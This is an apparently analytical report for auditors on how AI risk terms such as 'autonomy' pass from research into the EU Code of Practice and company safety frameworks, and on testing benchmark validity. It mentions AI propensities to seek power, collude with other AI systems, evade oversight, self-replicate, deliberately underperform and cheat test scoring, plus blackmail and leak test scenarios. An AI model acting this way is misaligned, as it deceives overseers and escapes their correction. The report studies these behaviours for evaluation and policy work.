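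Parts of Recital 110 are nearly identical to the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, from October 2023. Both warn that a single event could set off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". The recital attributes these concerns only to "international approaches", but such distinctive shared wording is strong evidence of copying. The G7 text in turn closely resembles promises that American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which already mentioned models that copy themselves or control physical systems. Those two phrases appear to have gone from a company promise to an intergovernmental code, then to a statute, then to the Code of Practice.

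### Evidence that the Code drew on the paper

Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later helped lead the drafting of the Code. Bengio chaired the working group on technical mitigation, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of the governance group. A different group handled risk assessment, which makes the overlap weaker evidence, although the leaders of all three groups signed the introduction to the second draft's safety chapter.

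The structure of the first draft suggests that its drafters drew on the paper, or on closely related research. Its headings, "Dangerous model capabilities" and "Dangerous model propensities", match the division Shevlane and colleagues had made. The propensities it listed included pursuing goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems, all of which closely resemble behaviours in the paper's short list of what alignment tests should look for.

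However, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names four other documents that its drafters used to check whether major international frameworks recognised a risk: the Hiroshima code, the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety, a report by a United Nations advisory body, and an OECD paper. Bengio also chaired the scientific report, so ideas from the 2023 paper could have reached the Code through that report. An auditor should therefore record a probable, perhaps indirect, influence rather than a documented borrowing.

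The second draft also dropped the word "dangerous" from both headings. The drafters explained in a note that they had clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves, and the draft includes a reminder that many of the listed capabilities have beneficial uses.

The drafters did not explain why "situational awareness" became "self-reasoning". Shevlane and colleagues (2023) used the older term for a model that knows facts about itself and whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. The second draft, from December 2024, defined self-reasoning as the ability to reason about and modify the environment, including the model's own implementation. The final Code kept the new name but put modification under item 10 and added the ability to know whether a test is under way. A test of whether a model notices that it is being evaluated therefore fits the 2023 paper and the final Code,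 but hardly fits the second draft. The new term may also have come from research, since Google DeepMind had given a group of tests that name earlier in 2024.

### How words travel

Many of these terms reach policy through government summaries. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) five days before it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The document lists practices that some companies already followed alongside others that researchers had only proposed, and it offers them as a "potential menu" without requiring any of them. Because both kinds appear together, a later reader can easily mistake a research proposal for established industry practice.

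The UK paper also moved one item from capability to propensity. Five months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had classed nearly the same thing as a capability. The UK paper lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an example of a controllability issue, which it defines as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that nobody wants, but in the same sentence it describes replication as "capabilities that could allow a model to copy and run itself". A company following the UK heading might test whether its model tries to copy itself unasked, while one following the 2023 table would test whether the model succeeds when told to.

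At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. The commitments gave the frameworks a common structure but no agreed list of capabilities, so each company still chose its own labels. Two companies' policies could therefore have a similar structure but use the same heading to mean different things.

Comparing company policies can make their wording more similar. METR compared them in *Common Elements* and also published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer. According to its opening paragraph, the template draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on *Common Elements*. An earlier version relied on the Code's third draft instead. METR released the template into the public domain, so any developer may copy it word for word. A phrase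 from one company's policy could therefore pass through METR's comparison and template into a competitor's policy. METR documented the first part of that route, but to show that a phrase had reached a particular company's policy this way, an auditor would still have to compare that policy with the template.

Laws can also adopt companies' terms by referring to industry practice. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The Code defines a best practice as one "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk, and there are few such providers. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs said they drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

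If most of these companies classified server-copying tests under "autonomy", that classification could become part of accepted practice without any official choosing it. The final Code limits this effect because its standard is often the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The third draft would have given companies more influence because it defined the state of the art partly by industry consensus.

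### Where one system card puts its tests

A system card reports a model's results under the company's labels, so an auditor should compare the card's headings with the categories in the company's framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The safety overview that opens its system card (OpenAI, 2026) states near the start that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

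The cybersecurity results therefore have a heading in the policy and a level under that heading. As a consequence, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. Before the release, it also announced that only a group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work.

The wording of the level also differs between documents. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model could count as Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able to do this across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The later phrase is looser because it allows a person to guide some of the steps. The change may only be meant to make the language plainer for general readers, but an auditor should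 record both versions and find out which one the testers applied. Both versions also depend on how much a model can do alone, although the heading is "cybersecurity", not "autonomy".

The card's "alignment evaluations" are harder to match to a framework category. The April 2025 framework tracked three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed some related topics, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, as research areas but set no High or Critical thresholds for them. Under that version, no capability threshold applied specifically to alignment scores, though a poor score could still influence the people who decided on the release. OpenAI may have added categories since, so an auditor should repeat the comparison with the version in force in September 2026.

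OpenAI also changed the card after publishing it. In a note dated September 22, the company said it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Within three weeks of the release, the same label covered two sets of tests for one model, so anyone who cites Astra's alignment results has to specify which set they mean.

On September 29 OpenAI added another appendix, on "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra. Because the heading is a product name, an auditor looking for evidence about autonomy could easily skip the appendix, even though always-on agents are an obvious place to look for it.

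A simple way to compare them is to list the card's headings in one column and the framework's categories in another, then draw lines between those that match. A test with no matching category may have no formal effect on a duty, however alarming its results. Categories that no test matches are at least as important, because the company may have promised to watch for a danger without publishing a test of it.

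### Mistakes in tracing

The same word can have two meanings even within one document. The Code lists the ability to operate autonomously as a capability. But its list of affordances gives "degree of model autonomy" as an example of the level of human oversight, which depends partly on how people use the model. A company could reduce this second kind of autonomy by requiring a person to approve every action, without changing the model's capability.

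The reverse mistake is to miss a concept because it has several names. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wrote about "self-proliferation", the UK government about "autonomous replication and adaptation", and the Code's drafters about models that "self-replicate". A search for any one of these phrases would miss the other two documents. The definitions also differ. Self-proliferation could include earning money to pay for more computing power, while the UK definition requires only that a model copy and run itself. A model might easily pass a test written for the UK definition and fail one written for the 2023 paper. An auditor should therefore search for descriptions of the behaviour as well as its names, and compare those descriptions before treating two names as equivalent.

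Another mistake is to assume that a later document came from an earlier one because it resembles it. Suppose a company publishes a framework in September 2025 with a risk list that closely matches the Code's list from July. The company may have copied the Code, but it may also have used METR's template, or kept wording from its own 2023 policy that the Code's drafters had read and borrowed. Publication dates can rule out some routes, but only tentatively, because people often share drafts privately for months before publishing them.

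## Checking whether the tasks measure what the label says

Once an auditor knows what "autonomy" means in a duty, the next step is to read the evaluation tasks and compare them with that meaning. Four checks help, listed here roughly from least to most work. The auditor checks whether the tasks cover the whole construct, whether the scores agree with scores on other tests of the same name (convergent evidence), whether they differ from scores on tests with other names (discriminant evidence), and whether they predict what models do outside the test.

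Anyone who can read the tasks can do the coverage check. The other three checks require scores for many models on several tests, which outsiders often lack.

All four apply to a particular use of a score, not to the test in general. A coding test may be good evidence that a model can repair web servers but poor evidence that it can run a business. The auditor should therefore write down the claim first, for example "a score below 60% shows that this model cannot carry out substantial projects unsupervised".

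### Coverage of the construct

To check coverage, the auditor breaks the definition into parts and counts the tasks that test each one. "Carrying out substantial projects unsupervised" plausibly includes planning work that takes days, noticing and correcting one's own mistakes, obtaining money or computing time, and deciding what to do when instructions are unclear. Suppose the twenty coding tasks from the earlier example all have clear instructions, end within an hour, and don't involve obtaining money or computing time, but twelve require the model to correct a mistake. Then twelve tasks test the second part and none test the other three, so a high score would be no direct evidence about those three.

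Psychologists call this problem construct underrepresentation. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends preventing it by mapping the construct before writing any test. A nomological network is a map that shows which narrow tasks make up a construct and how the construct should relate to others. In psychologists' network for reasoning, the tasks include continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. According to the same network, people who reason well should also tend to have good working memory.

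Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Under the first, a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, which is hard to establish inside a language model. Under the second, validity depends on whether people can justify the conclusions they draw from the scores. Freiesleben objects that this leaves the construct poorly described, but an auditor still needs part of the second approach, because a legal duty is a conclusion that someone draws from a score.

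Autonomy does not seem to have an established network, so people may dispute the auditor's list of parts. Publishing the list with the count at least lets them see where they disagree.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did a count of this kind for the EU's Code of Practice. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks the companies reported. They chose five of those benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then matched every question to the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. (The team worked with 13 capabilities, while the final Code has 14.)

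The model found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automating AI research. It found five on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. More than 100,000 questions were about the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact.

The study covered general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and bias. It left out the specialist tests of dangerous capabilities that developers and groups such as METR run, so the zeros are not surprising. An exam question could hardly test whether a model can copy itself to another server. Prandi and colleagues defend the choice by saying that specialist tests are often confidential and play no part in standardised public accountability. But they did not examine the tests most likely to detect these capabilities, so they go too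 far in concluding that no standardised way to detect them exists. Their narrower conclusion, that a company cannot show compliance using general benchmarks alone, is well supported.

The team also checked the model's classifications against 597 questions that experts had labelled. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). However, if only five questions in 194,955 concern autonomy, the sample of 597 probably contained none, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model identifies questions on rare topics.

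Prandi and colleagues point out that the large counts are less reliable than they look. The model classed 88,648 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as tests of hallucination, largely because a wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. Most of the 9,502 questions on "multiple modalities" contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

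Grouping the questions into broader risks requires further interpretation. The team calculated that 88% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control. The 88% includes all the questions on hallucination and discriminatory bias, which the team treated as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A company could therefore cite either 88% or 0.3% as its coverage of "manipulation" using the same set of questions.

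### Agreement with other tests of the same name

If two teams write separate tests of autonomy and both succeed in measuring it, models that do well on one test should also do well on the other. Researchers often check this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests rank the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Agreement is better evidence that both tests measure autonomy when they have little else in common. Two tests that share a grader, for example, may agree only because of that grader's biases.

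The grader can matter a great deal. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied five benchmarks of whether models help with harmful requests. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each consists of a set of requests and a grader, which is another language model instructed on what counts as unsafe. The study gave every set of requests to 13 open models and had all five graders score the same answers, which produced 25 combinations of request set and grader.

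The scorer for one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, counts almost any answer as unsafe, and it marked about 97% of the answers to that benchmark's own requests that way. The other four scorers marked 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers as unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details. A company that had promised to withhold any model with an unsafe rate above 30% would have released an average model from this group under two of the scorers and withheld it under the other three.

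A model's unsafe rate also tended to vary more when the scorer changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the requests changed (0.099). This was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

Rankings were steadier than rates, at least at the extremes. After the researchers excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, a version of Google's Gemma was among the three safest models in every combination. Two models that other developers had altered to rarely refuse were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one that its developers had tuned for finance ranged over nine places. Close decisions about a threshold seem more likely to involve mid-ranked models than those at the extremes.

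An auditor should treat the scorer as part of the test and record the grading model, its instructions and the cut-off along with the tasks. Two companies that use identical requests under the heading "harmful compliance" may be measuring different things if they score the responses differently.

### Distinctness from tests of other names

Two tests of the same name can also agree for a reason unrelated to the name. If almost every test ranks the largest models first, two autonomy tests will agree with each other, but each will also agree with a history quiz. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to deal with this, which was to compare agreement between tests of the same trait with agreement between tests of different traits. Applied to benchmarks, one part of their rule is:

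*average correlation (same label, different benchmarks) > average correlation (different labels, same benchmark)*

If a label fails this test, the choice of benchmark affects the ranking more than the label does. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the rule to ten categories of harm:

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
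| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

Three of the four passes are by less than 0.01. With only 13 models, chance could easily produce those passes and the narrow failures. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gaps of 0.33 to 0.40 in the last three categories. A developer that wanted a good ranking on "privacy" could probably find a benchmark that gave its model one.

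The researchers read the requests on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. For example, a user might ask how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others mark an answer as unsafe only if it gives steps that someone could follow. Fraud is more concrete, and benchmark designers seem to agree more on what counts as helping with it.

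Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so "privacy" requests in two benchmarks may concern different things. They treat the analysis as exploratory for that reason. This limitation matters less for an audit of labels, because a regulator or buyer who compares two "privacy" scores also matches them by name.

The two columns are nearly equal in the seven categories above the last three. Models that refuse to help with fraud mostly refuse to help with malware too, so a general tendency to refuse may explain much of the agreement.

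### Controlling for general ability

General ability is the most likely reason for unrelated capability tests to agree. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard statistical methods for extracting separate capabilities from benchmark scores often just capture model size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the tests in that study from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*.

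An auditor can make a similar adjustment with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two tests would agree among models of equal general ability. If r_AB is the correlation between tests A and B, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with general ability, the partial correlation is:

*r_AB·G = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))*

The product r_AG × r_BG is the correlation that A and B would have if general ability were the only thing linking them. The formula subtracts this from the observed correlation and rescales the difference.

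Suppose a company's autonomy test and an outside group's autonomy test correlate at 0.70 across twenty models, and each correlates at 0.80 with a broad measure of general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17.

Two tests of general ability would be expected to show nearly all of the 0.70 agreement, even if neither had anything to do with autonomy in particular. The figure therefore gives little support to the claim that both tests measure autonomy, though the company might have cited it as evidence. Each test also agrees more closely with the ability measure than with the other autonomy test, which is another warning sign.

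The tests may still measure autonomy. General ability may be a large part of what allows a model to work alone, in which case the calculation removes some of the autonomy along with the ability. The two tests might also measure different parts of autonomy, such as long-term planning and recovery from mistakes, that are only weakly related among equally able models. The calculation also doesn't show whether either test's cut-off is in the right place.

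The 0.17 is also imprecise, since with twenty models a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.6. If 10% of the variation in the ability scores were noise, correcting for it would lower the partial correlation to about −0.04. An auditor with only these numbers should report that the evidence for a separate "autonomy" construct is weak, not that the construct does not exist.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made this kind of adjustment for benchmarks of "agent safety", which test models that act through tools or judge such actions. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks and measured general ability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then removed the part of each benchmark's ranking of the models that the ability ranking predicted, and correlated what remained.

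One of the four, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. After the adjustment, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 across 19 models with safety on a separate test in which users try to trick models into giving harmful help. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result is fairly good evidence that AgentHarm deserves the label "harmful compliance". Wang and colleagues note that it is not evidence of general safety.

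AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. On R-Judge, another of the three, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. A buyer who saw only the AgentHarm score, under the heading "agent safety", would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the R-Judge score.

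The study also shows that correlations based on a few models can be misleading. With seven models, safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer that compares tests using only its last few models could easily find a spurious correlation.

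### Prediction of behaviour outside the test

Regulators mostly care about what a model will do in use, so the most important check is whether a score predicts that. Before comparing scores with behavior outside the test, an auditor should find out whether a high score requires the ability the test is named for. A simple way is to calculate what a rule that involves no reasoning would score.

Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides whether each one is unsafe. The version they used has 571 records, of which 52.7% are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A rule that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its score is:

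*F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690*

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. As a real monitor, the rule would be useless because it would stop every harmless job. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, gives the rule 0.5, the same as guessing. This weakness of F1 was already known, and an auditor needs only the answer key and the scoring formula to check for it in any similar benchmark.

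Wang and colleagues then compared three of the benchmarks with behaviour in other tests. In one test, models handled simulated retail customers. Their success correlated at 0.60 with general ability, but after adjusting for ability, the researchers could not detect a link between success and any safety score. This is the result one would hope for if the safety benchmarks measured something other than competence, but the study had too few models to rule out a moderate link.

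In another comparison, models had the chance to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. After the adjustment, correlations between the safety scores and good behaviour ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, and none was clearly different from zero. The researchers estimated the comparison's statistical power at only about 35%, so they would probably have missed a real link, and it remains unknown whether these benchmarks predict that kind of misconduct.

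More able models seemed to behave worse in these scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between ability and good behaviour across 21 models. When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. A company that had used the first figure to predict its next model's behaviour might have been badly wrong.

The outside behaviour in this study also came from tests, a limitation many deception benchmarks share. Records of real use would be better evidence. For example, a developer could compare the autonomy scores of its last ten models with how often each finished long jobs for customers without help. Outsiders rarely have such records, and catastrophic incidents will hopefully remain too rare for this kind of comparison.

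Different checks can also support different conclusions. Zhu studied 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard, including four "economic" benchmarks meant to reflect paid professional work or work with tools. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. In a structural check, Zhu looked for a separate factor, a hidden dimension that would explain why the economic scores rise and fall together, and found none under a rule fixed in advance. One general factor, which closely tracked the models' release dates, was enough to explain the pattern.

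A further check predicted the scores on each economic benchmark from the scores on the other 11. Predictions based on three factors were slightly more accurate than those based on a single average score, reducing the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The single average already explained 77% of the variation, which left limited room for improvement. The three factors did better with the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

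Zhu says the two checks give opposite results and recommends reporting which one a benchmark has passed. The results conflict less than that suggests, because the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks. The improvement is therefore evidence that a single average score misses something, but not that what it misses is specifically economic. Both checks also use only leaderboard data, and neither shows that the scores predict performance in paid work. These were not safety tests, but a company could likewise truthfully claim that its "autonomy" test adds predictive information even though the test does not measure a distinct ability.

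### What the Code of Practice requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's Code that governs evaluations of models with systemic risk. Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to evaluate models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three components.

- *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. A signatory might show this with large samples, repeated runs, or steps to keep test questions out of the training data.
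- *External validity* means that the results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test environment. Evidence might include a description of how the test differs from real conditions.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The phrase "construct validity" does not appear in the chapter. The European Commission explains that the Code's two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, deal with separate duties under Article 53 of the AI Act.

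The omission matters because a test can meet all three requirements and still have the wrong name. The twenty coding tasks might produce accurate scores, predict how well a model repairs servers for real customers, and give the same results in another laboratory, yet still not be a test of autonomy. External validity comes closest to covering this problem, but it concerns whether behaviour in the test carries over to the real world. A signatory could satisfy it for coding without considering whether coding ability indicates autonomy.

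Other provisions of the Code partly address the same issue. Measure 3.2 requires evaluation methods that are appropriate for the risk, along with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a signatory that tested for loss of control only with short coding problems might be in breach. The Code gives "controlling for confounding variables" as an example of how to show internal validity, and general ability could count as such a variable. Signatories must also use evaluations that are at least state of the art, so if researchers come to expect evidence of construct validity, the Code could require it without being amended.

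That expectation is not yet well established. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters*, and Zhu reports that only 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity. METR (2025) included the Code's three terms in its template for company frameworks, so copying that passage would not prompt a developer to check the label.

The Code gives the AI Office much of what it would need to do its own coverage check. In its report to the office, a signatory must describe the tasks, explain how it scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials could compare these with the definition of the risk and count the parts that the tasks don't cover. Five samples would often be too few to establish coverage on their own, but the office can ask for more.

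### When a crude test is good enough

One reply is that a test used as a warning only has to flag dangerous models often enough, even if it measures the named ability poorly. Suppose that 10 of 100 models could carry out harmful projects alone. A crude coding test flags 9 of those 10, along with 27 of the 90 harmless models. Three-quarters of its warnings are false, and it may measure little besides general ability. But if a warning only leads to a closer look, developers examine 36 models closely instead of 100 and miss one dangerous model.

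The Code treats the lighter evaluations during a model's development this way and exempts them from the rigour standard in Appendix 3. A false alarm at this stage wastes some time, and if a test misses a danger, the full assessment before release gives testers another chance to notice it. Demanding full evidence of construct validity for every such test could lead developers to test less often, which might well be worse.

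The same crude test is much harder to defend when a low score removes a safeguard. If all 64 models without a warning were released with no further checks, one of them would be dangerous. Under Appendix 2.2, low scores on light-weight benchmarks can help excuse a provider from outside evaluation. The rigour standard applies to those benchmarks but leaves out construct validity, so a provider could meet it with tests that miss part of the risk. False warnings can also make a crude test too disruptive. If every warning delayed a release by six months, 27 harmless models would be late.

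A test used only as a warning still needs evidence that it works. The reply works in the example only because the test catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models, and a developer can't know that figure without checking the test against a better measure. Correlation with general ability is less of a problem here, because more able models are probably more dangerous on average. But a test that mostly tracks general ability could miss a small, specialised model that is dangerous despite modest general ability.

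Developers can compensate for some weaknesses with a lower cut-off. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for problems such as testers failing to draw out a model's full ability, or the poor record of similar assessments. In the invented case, the company might lower its cut-off from 60% to 45%. A lower cut-off helps if the coding tasks measure the right ability imprecisely, but much less if they leave out part of that ability, because a model that is very good at earning money online could still score 30% on repairing servers. The auditor can separately test whether such a gap changed the company's duty by swapping in other tasks.

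## Autonomy

In AI policy, "autonomy" can refer to at least four things: working for a long time without help, speeding up AI research, taking actions that nobody checks before they take effect, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and obtains the money or computing power to keep running.

A model can have one of these without the others. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without doing any research. A model that excels at improving training code may be useless outside a laboratory that supplies the chips. A company can let a weak model send emails unchecked, which gives the model freedom from supervision but no new ability.

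### How the companies divided the label

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) made "model autonomy" one of four risk categories and included both replication and AI research in it. A model was rated Medium if it could rent a server, complete a small freelance job or do well-specified coding tasks on a toy project. It was rated High if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase. It was rated Critical if it could survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research fully autonomously.

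OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that was still rated above Medium after safeguards, and not to keep developing one that was still rated above High. Any one of the Critical abilities was enough for a Critical rating. But the High level described only machine-learning work, so a model that was good at replicating itself and poor at research could have gone from Medium to Critical with no warning level in between.

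Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the autonomy category with three others. OpenAI tests for "tracked" categories at each covered release. "Research" categories have no thresholds, but OpenAI lists potential responses for them.

| Heading from April 2025 | Status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | At High, stronger security. At Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
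| Long-range autonomy | Research | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Conversion to a tracked category |

The definitions changed too. In 2023, OpenAI's example of Critical AI research was a model that independently finds and validates a way to double computing efficiency. A single doubling might not be enough under the 2025 text, which requires a model to be a superhuman research agent, or to cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustain that for several months. For replication, the new definition added the ability to commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

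Anthropic had already stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replication was a trigger in the original 2023 policy, but in October 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at the level it first considered required the stronger safeguards. The same update added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress.

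In a log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks specified in its 2023 policy without first amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. Anthropic believed the new tasks better tested whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. An auditor who compared only the policy texts would have missed the change.

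Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had an "autonomy" category for models that acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has no such category. It has two levels for machine-learning research and a separate, lower level for "stealth and situational awareness", which covers a model's ability to evade basic oversight.

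All three companies therefore moved their formal thresholds from replication towards AI research. Their agreement is only modest evidence that the change was right, because they read one another's policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, credits Anthropic and Meta for parts of its approach.

### What counts as speeding up AI research

The companies now set their thresholds for AI research in quite different places.

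| Policy | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
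| Google, April 2026, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google, April 2026, automation | Fully automating any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

Anthropic has revised its wording several times in 2026. Version 3.0, in February, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April, specified overall progress.

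An example in the policy helps show how far apart the two readings are. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

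Researchers would have to speed up by more than a factor of three, because they also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Tripling algorithmic progress, as in the example, would take nine times (3²) the usual research labour. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would be √2, or 1.4, times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A model could therefore have met the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 while being far below it on the other.

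In July, version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Events unrelated to AI's abilities can therefore decide the result. For example, if a chip shortage halved the ordinary pace of progress and AI doubled it back to normal, a model that might have crossed the threshold in a normal year would not cross it.

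Once a model crosses the threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to have an outside reviewer examine any risk report on the model if the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must also delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. According to a footnote, Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so an auditor should check those documents before treating the threshold as a legal duty in California.

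### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a model can work without help, but its name is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, because models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

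METR computes the figure in four steps:

1. It pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring, and rescore them where necessary.
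4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, and it falls faster with task length when β is larger. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. Those two points determine the curve. An 80% chance requires (25/137)^β to equal 1/4, so β is about 0.815. The predicted chance of success on an eight-hour task is then about 26%.

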